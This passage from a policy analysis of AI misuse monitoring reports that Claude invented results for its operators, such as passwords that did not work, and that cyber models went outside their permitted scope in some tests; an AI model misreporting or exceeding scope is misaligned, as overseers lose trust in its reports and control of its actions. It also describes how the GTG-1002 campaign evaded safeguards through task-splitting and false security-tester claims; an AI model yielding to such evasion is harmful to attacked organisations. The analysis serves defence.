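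The researchers also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A Claude model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The classifiers flagged 60 per cent of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31 per cent in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, players working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, and programmers with security questions.

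These figures seem to be the closest a large provider has come to publishing error rates for monitoring, but they are a poor guide to how well monitoring would catch an attacker. They date from 2024, the two percentages concern fiction and role-play, and the comparison treats one model's labels as correct. A conversation that the classifiers missed may still have ended in a refusal.

### A hundred plotters among a hundred million users

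Monitoring for serious crime is difficult mainly because serious criminals are rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious harm, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The general formula is

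share of flags that are correct = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of users who are plotters, s the share of plotters the detector catches, and f the share of innocent users it flags. Here p is one in a million, so even a tiny f produces far more false alarms than true ones. "99.9 per cent of innocent users are never flagged" and "99.9 per cent of flagged users are innocent" are both true of this detector.

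If a human review then keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 plotters and 1,000 innocent people remain, so roughly one remaining case in 13 is a plotter. The review wrongly clears about four plotters, in addition to the ten the detector missed. The next table keeps the same human review and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Plotters left after review | Innocent people left after review | Share who are plotters |
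|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 86 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent | 86 | 100 | Nearly 1 in 2 |
| Detector catches 99 per cent but wrongly flags 1 per cent | 94 | 10,000 | 1 in 107 |
| Detector catches only 31 per cent | 29 | 1,000 | 1 in 35 |
| 1,000 users are plotters | 855 | 1,000 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

Making the detector more sensitive is a bad trade-off if it also makes the detector less selective. In the third row, the provider finds eight more plotters but also flags 9,000 more innocent people.

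The review is feasible. If each of the 100,000 flags takes ten minutes, roughly 100 full-time reviewers could finish in a month, after about 16,700 hours of work. The thousand innocent people still on the list after review are a bigger problem. If the provider banned everyone on the list, it would ban about 12 innocent people for every plotter. If it only kept their records longer and watched for a next step, most of them would never notice, though they would lose some privacy. So the list may justify monitoring people but not banning them, let alone reporting them to the police.

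Human review would probably remove fewer than 99 per cent of false alarms, because the people a detector wrongly flags include crime novelists, security researchers and people venting about a former employer. Their conversations may look much like a plotter's even to a careful reader. The reviewer has an advantage over the software if the record shows what else the person has been doing. A novelist's other requests are probably about chapters, and a security researcher's may include a client's contract.

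The example also assumes the detector checks each user only once. If it ran every month and made new mistakes each time, it would raise 1.2 million false alarms in a year. Repeated searches would give the provider another chance to catch the plotters it had missed, if they were still using the model.

A narrower search helps more than a slightly better detector. Suppose 80 of the 100 plotters are among a million users who have asked about some dangerous subject, and the provider searches only that group. The detector now flags 72 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, and the review leaves about 68 plotters and 10 innocent people. The search misses the 20 plotters outside the group, but most of the people left on the list are plotters. Refused requests can define such a group, because a user who keeps trying to get a forbidden answer is more likely than average to be dangerous. A provider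 that stopped refusing could still flag those requests silently, but the plotter would already have his answer.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

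The operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The framework divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had enough context to reveal the attack's malicious purpose. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude's training to avoid harmful behaviour therefore failed to stop the campaign, and stopping it depended on someone noticing the activity.

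Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude spent another two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on that stage. Humans made the important decisions, including when to move from scanning to attacking and which data to steal.

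Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type them. Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

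Anthropic confirmed that by then the group had carried out a "handful" of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies. In several of them Claude had collected login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. There was also evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans.

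Most of the roughly 30 targets have no confirmed breach, so the investigation may have prevented a good deal of harm, though some of those attacks could have failed anyway. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check everything. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it ran unnoticed. The company could see only what the group did with Claude, and nobody else has published an equally detailed account.

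The records also helped Anthropic improve the safeguards that act before a model answers. After the investigation, it strengthened its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### How other cases came to light

Some investigations begin with a refusal. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. A military institute was to carry out the work. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

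Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind the platform, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through business partners with zero data retention, where Anthropic had no logs to search. In this case, Claude's refusal blocked the request and gave investigators the clue, and monitoring revealed who else was involved. If Claude had answered, the investigators would have had to find one grant application among a very large number of legitimate ones.

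A second biology case from the same month took longer to detect. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only some of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given limited, mostly clerical help. The delay in detection did less damage than it might have, because refusal had already limited the help the researcher could get.

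Monitoring can also catch misuse early. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that its builder had used the later stages against real people. Monitoring can catch influence campaigns early too, because the people running them often write the material with a model before they publish it. A social network usually sees such a campaign only once its posts are circulating.

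Other operations had already reached the public. OpenAI banned Iranian accounts that had invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reported on a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reports that the investigation followed a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggested they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm the losses.

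The WhatsApp lead shows how much a provider may depend on other companies to find misuse. A request to translate a friendly message looks innocent to the provider, but the messaging service may receive complaints from the people who got the message. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection and investigations. The other two began with tips, one from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries and one from OpenAI.

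Computer break-ins leave investigators much less time than propaganda does. Anthropic describes criminals, probably connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Members of the same group spent roughly three weeks attacking other organisations using access to AI models stolen from one victim. A review that takes days would have been too late to stop the three-hour takeover, but it could have protected some of the later victims.

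### Counting what nobody found

All these cases come from providers' reports of misuse they detected. Anthropic writes that its September cases are the most notable and novel examples it has found, rather than typical misuse. The totals are also limited to detected misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Higher figures next year could reflect more misuse or better detection. Undetected misuse isn't counted, so the figures can't show what share of misuse the companies catch.

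A report of no misuse is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious use of Claude Fable or of Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. The models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for little more than two months, so attackers had little time to misuse it and investigators had little time to catch them. Some attackers may also have gone unnoticed.

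Providers could do more to measure publicly how much misuse they miss. They could pay testers to carry out imitation misuse projects from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the reviewers, and publish how many the reviewers found and how quickly. Dismissed flags and successful appeals would give a rough idea of how common false alarms are.

Outside tips can also help estimate how much misuse a provider detects itself. If a provider received 20 tips about real misuse and had already found 15 of the accounts, it would have caught three-quarters of that sample. The published reports mention tips that led to new discoveries, but not how many tips concerned accounts the company had already found. Such an estimate would also cover only misuse that outsiders can see. Scams have victims who complain and propaganda campaigns have readers, but outsiders are unlikely to notice someone quietly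 learning how to make a weapon.

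## Giving verified users fewer refusals

Under verified access, users prove who they are and what work they do, and the model then refuses fewer of their requests. This is the closest providers have come to replacing refusals with accountability. The most developed programmes are in cybersecurity, where a programmer and a thief may send the same request.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" was ambiguous, and that restrictions aimed at attackers had hindered honest work. According to Willison, individuals could get fewer refusals by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona checked.

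In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised objective criteria and automated checks, because it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison doubted that this democratised access, since the best tools still required a separate application.

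OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at three levels of access. The request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user and offered help with detecting the flaw. For a verified user, it wrote a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit that worked against it, but would not try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to specially approved users, wrote a program to try the exploit on a live website and tested the program on a local server.

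Since August the programme has been called Daybreak, and it has two tiers. OpenAI describes them as follows in its help pages.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults and organisations | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs | Writing exploits, penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) |
| Where refusals fall | Some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not the flagship Astra | General models including Astra, and models trained for security work |

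An individual must have a paid account, pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at sign-in. For organisations, Persona verifies the business and OpenAI then does its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red customers must also use a company-controlled login. Everyone must agree to work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

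An identity check can't confirm that a researcher has permission for the work. For GPT-6 Cyber, the security model it released in November, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. But researchers set the scope of their work themselves, so a dishonest one can claim permission he doesn't have.

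### How much the tiers unlock

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The same month, OpenAI published one measure of how far its tiers reduce them. Its staff collected advanced requests, such as ways to get round a login check or to combine several flaws into one attack, and counted how many each model completed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

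| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's training. On requests this advanced, verifying their identity gains users almost nothing unless the provider also gives them a model trained to refuse less. However, OpenAI chose these requests to test its Red models. Blue probably helps far more with everyday defence, though OpenAI gave no figure for that.

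In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can let someone into another person's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would still block verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. A penetration tester may have good reason to want the tool, but it would be just as useful to a thief, so in this case OpenAI is relying on what it knows about the customer.

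Red customers still get some refusals, and GPT-6 Cyber limits requests that could lead to severe damage to critical infrastructure. Daybreak also doesn't include zero data retention, and customers who have arranged it separately generally need Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

Individuals can lose Blue access by switching off the required account security or removing their last approved key. They then have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI says support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain why it failed. The company also once removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply too.

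### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. At first it turned away organisations with zero data retention, according to its application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. In October it introduced three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations, and covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real.
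- Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation write exploits and carry out penetration tests.
- Specialized Access lets up to 25 people test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Anthropic asks for more specific evidence at the higher tiers than OpenAI's help pages describe. A penetration-testing firm can qualify through a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though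 high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic also told an approved customer, in a letter published by Fintable (2026), that ransomware development stays blocked whatever a customer's status. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only people who disclose it. The bans on particular acts are more useful because they also apply to a verified customer who lies.

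Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, although customers with an existing exemption for its most powerful models can keep zero data retention for internal work. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A virologist who passes every check still meets the same biology filter as everyone else.

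### Matching credentials to knowledge

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed a more precise system, in which each credential gives access to a particular kind of knowledge. His leading example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system and has split that project into harmless-looking questions.

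The system would work in four steps:

1. The provider and outside experts sort knowledge into categories by field and risk. For a dangerous pathogen, they would separately assess how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and operate the equipment, and ask how often each piece of knowledge serves harmless or harmful ends.
2. They attach a credential to each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology needs none, gene-editing protocols need an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
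3. As the model writes an answer, the system identifies its category and looks up whether the user holds the right credential.
4. If the user doesn't, the response depends on how sure the system is. It refuses clear cases and names the missing credential. In doubtful cases it may let the model write the answer, but it keeps fuller records and reviews the answer before the user sees it.

For the third step, a provider could adapt the classifiers it already runs, though a strong model may produce answers that a weaker classifier doesn't understand. Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate module of the model. An attacker who tried to avoid detection by keeping a module switched off would also lose the knowledge inside it. This idea is entirely theoretical, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested any of the methods for sorting answers in this way.

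The proposal could loosen or tighten a model's restrictions. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, some honest users gain an answer and none lose one, but safety suffers if attackers can pass the checks. If the provider also asks for credentials before answering questions that it now answers freely, it inconveniences honest users but makes it harder for attackers to split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. That share is small, but the burden would fall mostly on biologists and their students.

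An identity check would cost less than $2 per user, and Wybitul thinks it would be useful mainly for creating an audit trail and deterring some misuse. He concedes that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Anthropic's Clio. Clio would only partly address these risks, because Anthropic switches off some of the tool's privacy protections when it needs to trace misuse to an account. Wybitul also concedes that certificates that aren't available worldwide would shut out legitimate researchers, and suggests working with regional authorities and approving those researchers by hand in the meantime.

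I think the title claims too much, at least for biology. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle a pathogen safely, which a weapons scientist may also be able to do. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases might well have held the right certificates, but that would not have revealed what they were concealing.

### What a name adds afterwards

Verifying users' identities makes bans harder to evade. To return, a banned user would need someone else's identity document and a new hardware key, or a different company with its own registration and certified staff.

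Verification also gives the police a person to look for and a victim someone to sue. In Becker's terms, a user who knows this faces a higher chance of punishment, p. The loss, s, may rise as well, because a penetration-testing firm that a provider expels for misuse could lose clients and accreditation. Such a ban could ruin the firm but would barely affect a fraudster with a throwaway account, so verified access gives the provider, a private company, some deterrent power of its own.

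Monitoring also becomes more manageable. Suppose that five of a programme's 5,000 users misuse it, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of misusers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others because honest penetration testing looks much like an attack. It would flag four or five misusers and about 250 innocent people. That error rate would be unworkable among 100 million users, but reviewers can compare 250 cases with the work described in each application and telephone the employers.

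Little public evidence shows whether any of this happens. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's announcements of April, May and August and its help pages don't report how many people applied, how many it rejected or how many approved users it caught misusing a model. Anthropic's programme page doesn't give these figures either.

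### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and whatever the thief does with it is logged under the owner's name. Hardware keys are a good defence against the most common thefts, because a criminal who tricks someone into revealing a password can't log in with it alone. OpenAI also disables password and text-message logins on individual Daybreak accounts and imposes a 48-hour wait when someone recovers an account with a recovery key. These measures help little if malware takes over the user's computer after login.

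Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use only keys that expire within seven days, and on 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting their keys altogether. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief can't use a stolen key without also getting into the customer's network.

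An insider who plans to misuse the model can pass the identity check without lying about who he is. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers and admits only members of the team named in the application, which keeps the number of suspects small if something goes wrong. But an employee with a clean record may still misuse his access later, for example after a quarrel with his manager, and his employer may be reluctant to report him.

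Resale is a more serious problem because it can put many unknown people behind one verified name, as the reseller in Anthropic's biology cases did. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to pass on their access without approval, but they make exceptions because most small businesses buy their security from other firms. OpenAI says approved firms can build Daybreak models into products and services for their own clients through a partner programme. Anthropic approves each service separately. It allows a firm's staff to use Claude for a client who receives only finished work, and it allows some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet allow products in which customers write their own prompts, so it can still check whoever controls the model.

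Even an honest, verified user can't be fully accountable for what a model does on its own. IBTimes Australia reports that in OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside its permitted scope in 5.51 per cent of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. Verifying users doesn't prevent such accidents, so the provider still needs to limit what the model will do.

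### People who cannot be verified

Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier from either company. At OpenAI, that tier leaves ordinary safeguards in place on Astra and several newer models. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so researchers in some countries may be ineligible regardless of the quality of their work. Anyone who passes verification also gives up anonymity, which matters to researchers who publish under a pseudonym.

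Approval can be quick for users who meet the criteria. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This single case is weak evidence of how approval works for people whose documents or employers are harder to check.

According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained to TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The complaint is strongest for work such as writing exploits, which neither company fully unlocks for individuals. It is weaker for reviewing code and fixing known flaws, which Anthropic says its generally available models already do for anyone.

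A well-funded attacker may find the checks easier to pass than a self-taught researcher does. Under Red Team Access, the GTG-1002 operators would have needed more than a claim to work for security companies. They would have needed an established firm, certified testers and evidence of earlier work. These requirements would probably have delayed them and left records for investigators, but a state that plans ahead can set up such a firm. A talented student in a country that Daybreak doesn't cover has no comparable way to get access.

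Verified access also brings back the advance licensing that Blackstone opposed, because users need permission before they can ask. It is fairer than a bare refusal in some respects. Applicants know what to submit, and Anthropic sets target dates for most decisions and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. But the company that issues the licence also reviews its own rejections, and at OpenAI an applicant who fails verification may never learn why.

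## Bans, police reports and prosecution of misusers

A provider can warn, suspend or ban a user by its own decision. It can also report him to the police, and from then on police, prosecutors and judges decide what happens to him. For ChatGPT, the sanctions in order of severity are:

| Sanction | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or ended chat | Software | A request for sexual material involving children, or signs of a fixation on violence | None announced |
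| Temporary suspension | OpenAI, perhaps automatically | The same kind of request, or several ended chats | Unclear |
| Ban | Trained reviewers | A serious breach of the usage policies | To OpenAI |
| Removal of linked accounts | OpenAI | The banned person controls them | To OpenAI |
| Report to the police | OpenAI's legal experts, after a deeper investigation | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | None announced |
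| Prosecution | Prosecutors and courts | Proof of a crime | To a higher court |

### From a warning to a ban

The mildest sanctions add little more than a notice to a refusal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users who ask ChatGPT for sexual material involving children see a warning that directs them to specialist help and lose access to their account for 24 hours. If they keep trying, OpenAI bans them permanently.

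OpenAI announced a similar sequence for violence on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, the model will also be more cautious with information the user could misuse. Using monitoring to help decide whom to refuse is fairer than refusing everyone, but OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, and a crime novelist could produce them without knowing it. In the same announcement, OpenAI restricted details of past mass attacks for all users, whatever their age or reason for asking.

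A banned user can appeal only to OpenAI. The company can wrongly uphold a ban or wrongly lift one, as its reversal in the stalking case behind the April 2026 court order suggests.

A ban is often the only publicly known sanction against organised groups abroad. HotNews.ro's *Raport OpenAI* describes accounts that OpenAI suspended because they were used to run a romance scam against Indonesian men, which probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI also blocked someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who was working on a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The Chinese authorities are unlikely to prosecute him for it.

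### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, the account contained graphic descriptions of gun violence, and several reviewers urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the local authorities. The leaders decided not to, and the company closed the account. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling the police.

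On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed a teacher and five pupils before killing herself. Nine people died, including her. Some reports give higher figures because the police first announced ten deaths, including the shooter's, and corrected the number the next day (Global News, 2026). SeekYourSounds (2026) confirms the lower total, with six victims at the school and two at the home.

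After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. OpenAI gave the account to the police, met Canadian ministers on 24 February and sent them O'Leary's letter two days later. In April Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

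O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A reviewer no longer has to find the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat, because a user may be dangerous without discussing them. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on how sensitive the flagging software is.

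According to the letter, OpenAI worked on the new criteria "several months" earlier, so it may have adopted them before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Without such a review, the new criteria help only with people whom the software flags from then on, and someone banned in June would remain unreported even if the new criteria called for a report.

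Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. According to Michigan Public's *Suspect in Canada school shooting was an 18-year-old* (2026), the police had already been called to the shooter's home over mental-health concerns. If OpenAI had also reported her, eight months before the attack, they might have taken her more seriously, or they might have visited, found no crime and left.

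Sources also disagree about what she used ChatGPT for. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she relied on it heavily to plan the shooting, while OpenAI says it saw no imminent planning in the account it banned. Both could be true if the planning was in the second account. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and wants the chat logs published, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

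Banning the user without reporting her to the police was probably the worst available response. She learned that someone had noticed her, OpenAI could no longer monitor that account, and the police received no information. When a case worries reviewers but falls short of the threshold for a report, a provider may do better to leave the account open, restrict the model's answers and keep watching. Few companies will want to do this, because they would be knowingly serving someone who had frightened their staff.

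### Whether banned users come back

The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned after being banned, and the operator of the platform that gave biologists covert access to Claude returned within days of Anthropic's ban. Dupré reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people who lose an account to open a new one. That is reasonable advice for someone locked out by mistake, but it defeats the purpose of a ban for violence.

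These cases show that banned users can easily return, but not how many do. OpenAI's transparency page gives no number of bans, successful appeals or returning users. The company could publish a minimum number of returning users by counting new accounts that share a device or payment card with a banned one.

### How often providers contact the police

Police forces and other agencies can ask a provider for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives these totals for January to June 2026:

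| Type of request or report | Number |
|---|---|
| Government requests for data other than content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | 28 |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation made by OpenAI | 126,597 |

OpenAI announced in October that it had contacted the police about violence on its own initiative over 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, a figure the page does not include. That is a little more than two reports a day, compared with about 700 child-exploitation reports a day in the first half of the year. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI reported roughly one in a million of them to the police for violence, or fewer.

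HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. It draws on a British public inquiry set up after a man murdered three girls in Southport in 2024. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that experts on the company's legal team make the decisions.

Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge, or how often the police found a real danger. OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data.

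Anthropic has not published a total for the cases it refers to the police. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* found that the company's report on government requests lists no emergency requests for the second half of 2025 and leaves out cases Anthropic refers to the police itself. Yet Anthropic's security team routinely reports threats to police departments around the United States and follows worrying users over time in a "person-of-interest process", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026).

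### What happened to people whom providers reported

News reports describe four such cases from 2026 in some detail.

| Chat | What the user wrote | Who told the police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Florida, from March | He planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend | OpenAI, through the FBI | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Claude, San Francisco, 14 August | He had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | Anthropic, four days later | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
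| Claude, Florida, 26 September | She would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office | Anthropic | Felony charge on 30 September |
| Claude, South Korea, 24 November | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic, through the FBI | Home searched on 2 December, nothing found |

Only the ChatGPT case has led to a guilty plea, and the evidence went well beyond the chats. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst, told ChatGPT that he was tracking his former girlfriend's schedule and had bought several guns, according to ABC Color's *Condenan a un hombre en Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026). When deputies visited the woman, she showed them threatening messages he had sent her directly. She had blocked him, but he kept contacting her from numbers generated by phone apps, as IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports. He pleaded guilty to aggravated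 stalking, illegal use of a phone and written threats to kill. His sentence includes two years of electronic monitoring, mental-health treatment and a ban on contacting her. The deal spared him prison and a formal conviction, and the judge accepted it only after the woman had agreed to it.

Zhou's lawyer said that Zhou had never owned the guns, but OpenAI's report was still useful because it led deputies to a woman who was already being stalked. Although the chats began in March, the sheriff's office didn't hear of them until May, six days before the arrest, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. The published accounts don't show how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

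The three people Anthropic reported all gave harmless explanations. The man in San Francisco said he had been joking, and the woman in Florida said she used Claude as a diary. The South Korean man told police he had sworn at the chatbot because he disliked its answers. Officers searched his flat for explosives while a special forces unit stood by, then decided he was no danger and closed the investigation on the spot. They were still considering whether they could charge him.

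Two of the three had threatened Anthropic itself. A company has good reason to take such threats seriously. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that within days of the San Francisco messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But a company is a poor judge of how credible a threat is when it is also the target. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do without specifying who decides, how quickly or against what threshold. He does not object to either of the American reports.

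In a fifth case, police in San Antonio arrested a 22-year-old man in August over questions in a Claude chat about shooting at a nearby primary school. The FBI had alerted the police, but Tom's Hardware does not say who alerted the FBI.

South Korean police found their suspect through his internet address, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). He had apparently made no effort to hide, though a careful thief would. These cases also concern threats that people typed, not harm they did with a model's answers, so they are weak evidence that the police could catch someone who had used a model to write an exploit.

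### When a private chat becomes a criminal threat

The charge against the Florida woman depends on other people being able to read her AI chat. State law makes it a felony to threaten a mass shooting in writing "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". She wrote to a program, and the other people who could view the message were Anthropic's reviewers, who saw it because the company monitors what users write. Writing the same sentence in a paper diary locked in a drawer would probably not have broken this law.

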